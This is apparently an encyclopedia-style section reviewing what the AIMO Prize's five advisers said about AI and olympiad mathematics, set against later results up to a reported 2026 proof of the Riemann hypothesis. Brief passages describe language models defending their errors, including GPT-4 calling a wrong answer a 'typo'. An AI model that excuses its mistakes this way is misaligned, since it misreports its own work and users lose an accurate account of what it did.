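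## What the advisers have said about AI and mathematics

The five mathematicians on the advisory committee have said little about AI on the prize's behalf, and most of it dates from 2023 and early 2024, before any AI system had earned even a silver-medal score at the IMO. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, so readers can now compare the advisers' early expectations with what happened.

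### Smith on conversation and reasoning

In XTX Markets' November 2023 release launching the prize, Smith called AI's ability to imitate a person in a written exchange remarkable, but said it worked best where people had already put plenty of relevant material on the internet. He said that imitating "a creative mathematician" engaged in abstract reasoning would be "a far more demanding task". In April 2024, when XTX Markets (2024) opened the first progress prize, he said that AI could already simulate "casual human blather" and that he hoped the contest would reveal whether it could begin to simulate "proper reasoning".

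Smith was right about which would come first. ChatGPT could hold fluent conversations in 2022, but AI did not reach a gold-medal score until 2025. He did not predict how long the harder task would take, so the full marks in July 2026 do not contradict him.

His point about human material has held up less well. Olympiad mathematics turned out to have plenty of it, and Team Numina told XTX Markets that collecting more than 800,000 competition problems and solutions had been a key to its win. AlphaProof used far fewer human proofs. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a language model translated about a million problems into formal statements, and a second network searched for a proof or disproof of each. The system trained on every proof that Lean verified, which helped it solve harder problems. People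 had written the original problems, but the system produced its own proofs. Because a computer can check proofs, a shortage of human text is a smaller obstacle in mathematics than in conversation.

### Loh on stubborn mistakes and proof

In Opdyke's 2024 article about his appointment, Loh said he had asked ChatGPT questions in more than 100 talks, on topics the audience proposed. He said its answers were usually as good as a strong high-school student's across many subjects, but that it sometimes made a mistake and then stuck to it "in ways that people would not".

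Loh did not publish the questions or count the mistakes, so this is only his impression. But the audiences chose the topics, so he could not easily favour those ChatGPT handled well.

In the same article he said that IMO problems are difficult because they involve many successive layers of reasoning. A single error can invalidate the whole argument. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 20-step argument correctly only 36% of the time. If it produces justifications for its mistakes instead of corrections, the argument stays wrong. Loh expected the next big breakthrough to come from "solidifying the concept of proof", and said the prize gave researchers a useful target.

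Later work supports him on proof. AlphaProof relied on Lean to reject bad arguments, and DeepSeek trained one model to mark another's proofs. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quoted OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that his team had to go beyond training on answers that a computer can mark right or wrong. Wei also said that the model "knew" it had no correct solution to problem 6 and did not submit one. That would be a clear improvement on the ChatGPT that Loh described, though it is a developer's account of a single problem. The AIMO Prize did not announce a contest that rewards proofs until June 2026.

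Loh was more enthusiastic after AlphaProof's result in July 2024. He explained that national coaches, who choose the IMO problems together, reject any proposal that resembles an earlier problem, even one from an obscure old contest, so students who have learned by copying worked examples tend to get stuck. In his view, AlphaProof's success was different from a language model passing a standardised test by matching patterns, and it went to "the heart of discovery". This is a strong argument that AlphaProof did not rely on memorised solutions, but a weaker one that it did not rely on familiar methods, since a standard technique may still solve a new problem.

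### Gowers and the marking of AlphaProof

Opdyke's article quotes Gowers, although XTX did not when it announced his appointment. Gowers said that machine learning had been spectacularly successful in several areas but still lagged on tasks that need multi-step reasoning. He said that advanced mathematics had become "a major frontier for AI" and that crossing it could open up a new wave of applications. Gowers probably made this statement for the prize, because the article's quotation from Tao repeats Tao's words from the launch release. No other statement by Gowers for the prize is known.

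Five months after Gowers joined the committee, he and Myers marked AlphaProof's solutions to the 2024 IMO for Google DeepMind, not for the AIMO Prize. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Gowers and Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points. The gold cut-off was 29, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached.

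Gowers called the program's ability to find a "non-obvious construction" very impressive and "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

He also qualified it by pointing to the time AlphaProof had needed, which was more than 60 hours for some problems. Scientific American quoted him as saying that human competitors with that much time per problem would "undoubtedly have scored higher". He added that the system was still well beyond what automatic theorem provers could do before. He noted that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, though he thought the program had done the essential mathematics.

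Some readers suspected a more serious flaw, that people had done part of the work by supplying the answer to Problem 6. The problem was to find the smallest possible value of a certain constant, and the answer, 2, appeared in the Lean statement that Google DeepMind published. Gowers replied that the program had not been told what to prove. He said it had generated several hundred guesses, many of them equivalent, eliminated most by finding simple counterexamples, and then tried to prove the few that were left. Google DeepMind likewise says that AlphaProof both determined the answers and proved them.

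His reservations about time and translation applied to AlphaProof but not to some later systems. OpenAI's 2025 model kept to the students' time limit and needed no translation. It also had no tools, so it reached gold without the symbolic methods on which Gowers's research group concentrates. But symbolic methods had done well the year before. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic engine, which draws conclusions by fixed logical rules, and solved its problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version.

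Gowers made another optimistic statement for a separate project that XTX funded. Numina, the non-profit behind the first winning team, quoted him on formalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a language such as Lean. He said that if AI learned to do this automatically and to a high standard, it would probably be "a game changer" for how mathematicians produce and share their work.

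### Tao's talk in Bath

In the launch release, Tao told XTX Markets that using AI on advanced mathematics remained "an incredibly complicated and multifaceted challenge", and that researchers should therefore try several approaches and benchmark each one. The prize was to provide "at least one such set of benchmarks", which the public could also follow. The progress prizes provided such a benchmark for open models, since every team in a round had the same hidden problems, hardware and time limit. They did little to compare open models with closed ones, apart from the experiment with o3-preview.

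Tao gave a much fuller view in July 2024, in a talk to the contestants at the IMO in Bath. He was not speaking for the prize, although Coyle spoke about it immediately afterwards and Tao presented the award to Team Numina at the same olympiad. In *AI's Role in Transforming Mathematics*, Tao described research as "definitely not the same" as competition mathematics, despite some overlap in skills. Research problems can take months rather than hours, and a mathematician who fails to solve one may have to change it.

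Tao was cautious about language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 had solved a simplified version of a 2022 IMO problem, but he called this "an extremely cherry-picked example" and thought the success rate over hundreds of problems at that level was about 1%. He also described how the model, asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, first answered 120, then worked through the sum step by step, reached the correct answer of 92, and called the 120 a typo. Tao said the model was guessing what would most naturally come next, and that this sometimes worked.

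Tao's examples of useful AI all had a person in charge. In one, researchers trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number derived from the way the knot crosses itself, from about 20 geometric measurements. Its predictions were right about 90% of the time but came without an explanation. By changing one measurement at a time, the researchers found that only three mattered much. They plotted those three and guessed a formula, which turned out to be wrong, then corrected it and proved the new version themselves. Tao had also asked GPT for ways to attack a problem of his own. Five of its ten suggestions were unhelpful or things he had already tried, but one of the others was the right approach, which he had missed.

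He therefore thought that "we are still a long way away from" computers solving mathematical problems directly, though some people hoped for this within a few years. He expected AI to serve as a useful assistant for at least the next few years. He also said that AI was not close to solving a large majority of competition problems, let alone research problems.

The forecast about competitions was out of date almost at once. Google DeepMind announced its four solutions on 25 July, five days after the prize presentation. Tao had allowed that specialised systems could handle a narrow range of problems, which partly covers AlphaProof, but general language models solved five of the six IMO problems a year later. The forecast about research lasted longer. The Riemann hypothesis was proved 28 months after the talk, so those who had hoped for direct solutions within a few years were right.

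### Tao's warning about comparisons

When companies announced gold-level scores in July 2025, Tao wrote on the social network Mastodon that AI's capability can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on the resources and help a system gets and on how its developers report the results, so a task is not simply within or beyond AI's ability.

He asked readers to imagine changing the olympiad for human teams. The full text, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduced, lists seven changes. The students might get several days per problem, or questions that their team leader has rewritten in a more convenient form. They might use calculators, proof assistants and the internet, work together, or get hints from the leader. The leader might submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Students who could not reliably win bronze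 under normal rules might then reliably win gold.

Selection alone can raise a team's score considerably, even if no student improves. If each student has a one-in-three chance of solving any given problem, and marks are all or nothing, a student working alone will solve two of the six on average, for 14 points. If six such students work independently and the leader can recognise a correct solution, the chance that at least one of them solves a given problem is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91%. The team will then average about 38 points, which was enough for gold in 2025.

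Most of the changes on Tao's list match something an AI developer has done. AlphaProof had days of computing time, and people rewrote the questions for it. Google's 2025 model combined several lines of thought, and its instructions included general hints on IMO problems. DeepSeek's system chose from thousands of proofs. Silent withdrawal is the hardest to detect, because a company that fails doesn't have to tell anyone it tried.

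*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepted Tao's objections but argued that they mattered mainly for comparing one model with another. Almost any high-school student would still score zero with nearly all of these advantages. That is fair, because choosing the best of six attempts doesn't help when nobody can solve the problem. The scores were therefore good evidence that the models could solve hard problems, but much weaker evidence of how they ranked against each other or against the students. Tao's conclusion was about such comparisons, and he said he had no single result in mind.

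IMO coordinators graded Google's solutions, but Scientific American quoted a statement by the IMO's president, Dolinar, that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including the computing power they used and any human involvement. Tao wanted a controlled test with a method that the competing teams had not chosen. He did not mention the AIMO Prize, but its Kaggle contests come close to such a test, because the organisers set the problems and the limits and run the programs themselves.

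In December 2025, Tao wrote in *I doubt that anything resembling genuine AGI is within reach* that he doubted current tools could lead to artificial general intelligence, but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. By this he meant an ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which might involve chance, brute force or tricks from the training data. He wrote that cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but are much more separate in AI tools.

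The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not settle whether he was right, because he defined cleverness by how a system finds an answer, and cleverness might be enough to solve even a very hard problem. The distinction matters less to a mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, since a correct proof is valid whichever ability produced it.

### Buzzard on medals and research

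Buzzard's only known remark explicitly as an AIMO adviser, in December 2025, was about where to discuss the prize. He said more about its purpose in October 2024, when he was already an adviser but posting as an ordinary member of the Lean forum. In the thread Rute had started, he explained why a bare answer could earn credit in the progress prizes, though he would give it nothing in a proof contest. In AIMO, he wrote, "even getting the right answer is supposed to be hard". The Dodola airlines question was an exception, at least for a computer.

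He was sceptical about the gold-medal scores of 2025. Scientific American quoted a forum post in which he recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with his IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". The medal had shown talent, but he still lacked the years of study that research requires.

In Felix, the student newspaper of Imperial College London, he made the related argument that AI systems were mostly tested on olympiad problems or undergraduate material, which he called "problems which humans already know how to solve". He said that to speed up mathematics, machines would have to understand work at the edge of current research. He was discussing his own two-year project, which will translate statements from recent journal papers into a formal language and publish them as a dataset. Jasutan's *Generous donation to advance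 AI for mathematics* names XTX as the founding donor of the fund that supports the project. XTX is therefore funding both an olympiad prize and a project that he justifies by the limits of olympiad problems.

The Riemann hypothesis was the kind of test Buzzard wanted, because there was no human solution that a model could have seen. The proof came 16 months after the first gold scores. His comparison with a new undergraduate was a sound warning against assuming that a medal shows research ability, but it was a misleading guide to how far AI still had to go, because a human medallist usually needs many years of training to reach the research frontier.

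### Olympiad success and research ability

The advisers agreed that olympiad problems require real reasoning, but they disagreed about how close that reasoning is to research. Loh saw success on deliberately unfamiliar problems as a step towards discovery, and Smith treated the contest as a measure of creative mathematical thinking. Tao and Buzzard put more weight on the differences. A researcher needs specialist knowledge and may work for years on what turns out to be the wrong question, whereas an IMO contestant knows that each problem has a solution within reach of a good student. Gowers praised AlphaProof's inventiveness without claiming that it could do research.

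The speed of later progress somewhat supports Loh's view. If olympiad and research mathematics had little in common, it would be surprising for AI to master both within 16 months. But the developers could have improved their systems in many ways in that time, including by training them on research mathematics, so the sequence does not prove that skill at one led to skill at the other.

The latest of these remarks dates from December 2025, eleven months before the Riemann proof, and any of the five may have changed his mind since. Tao's forecast in Bath is the most clearly outdated. His warning about comparisons has lasted better because it concerns how to read a score, however good the models become.
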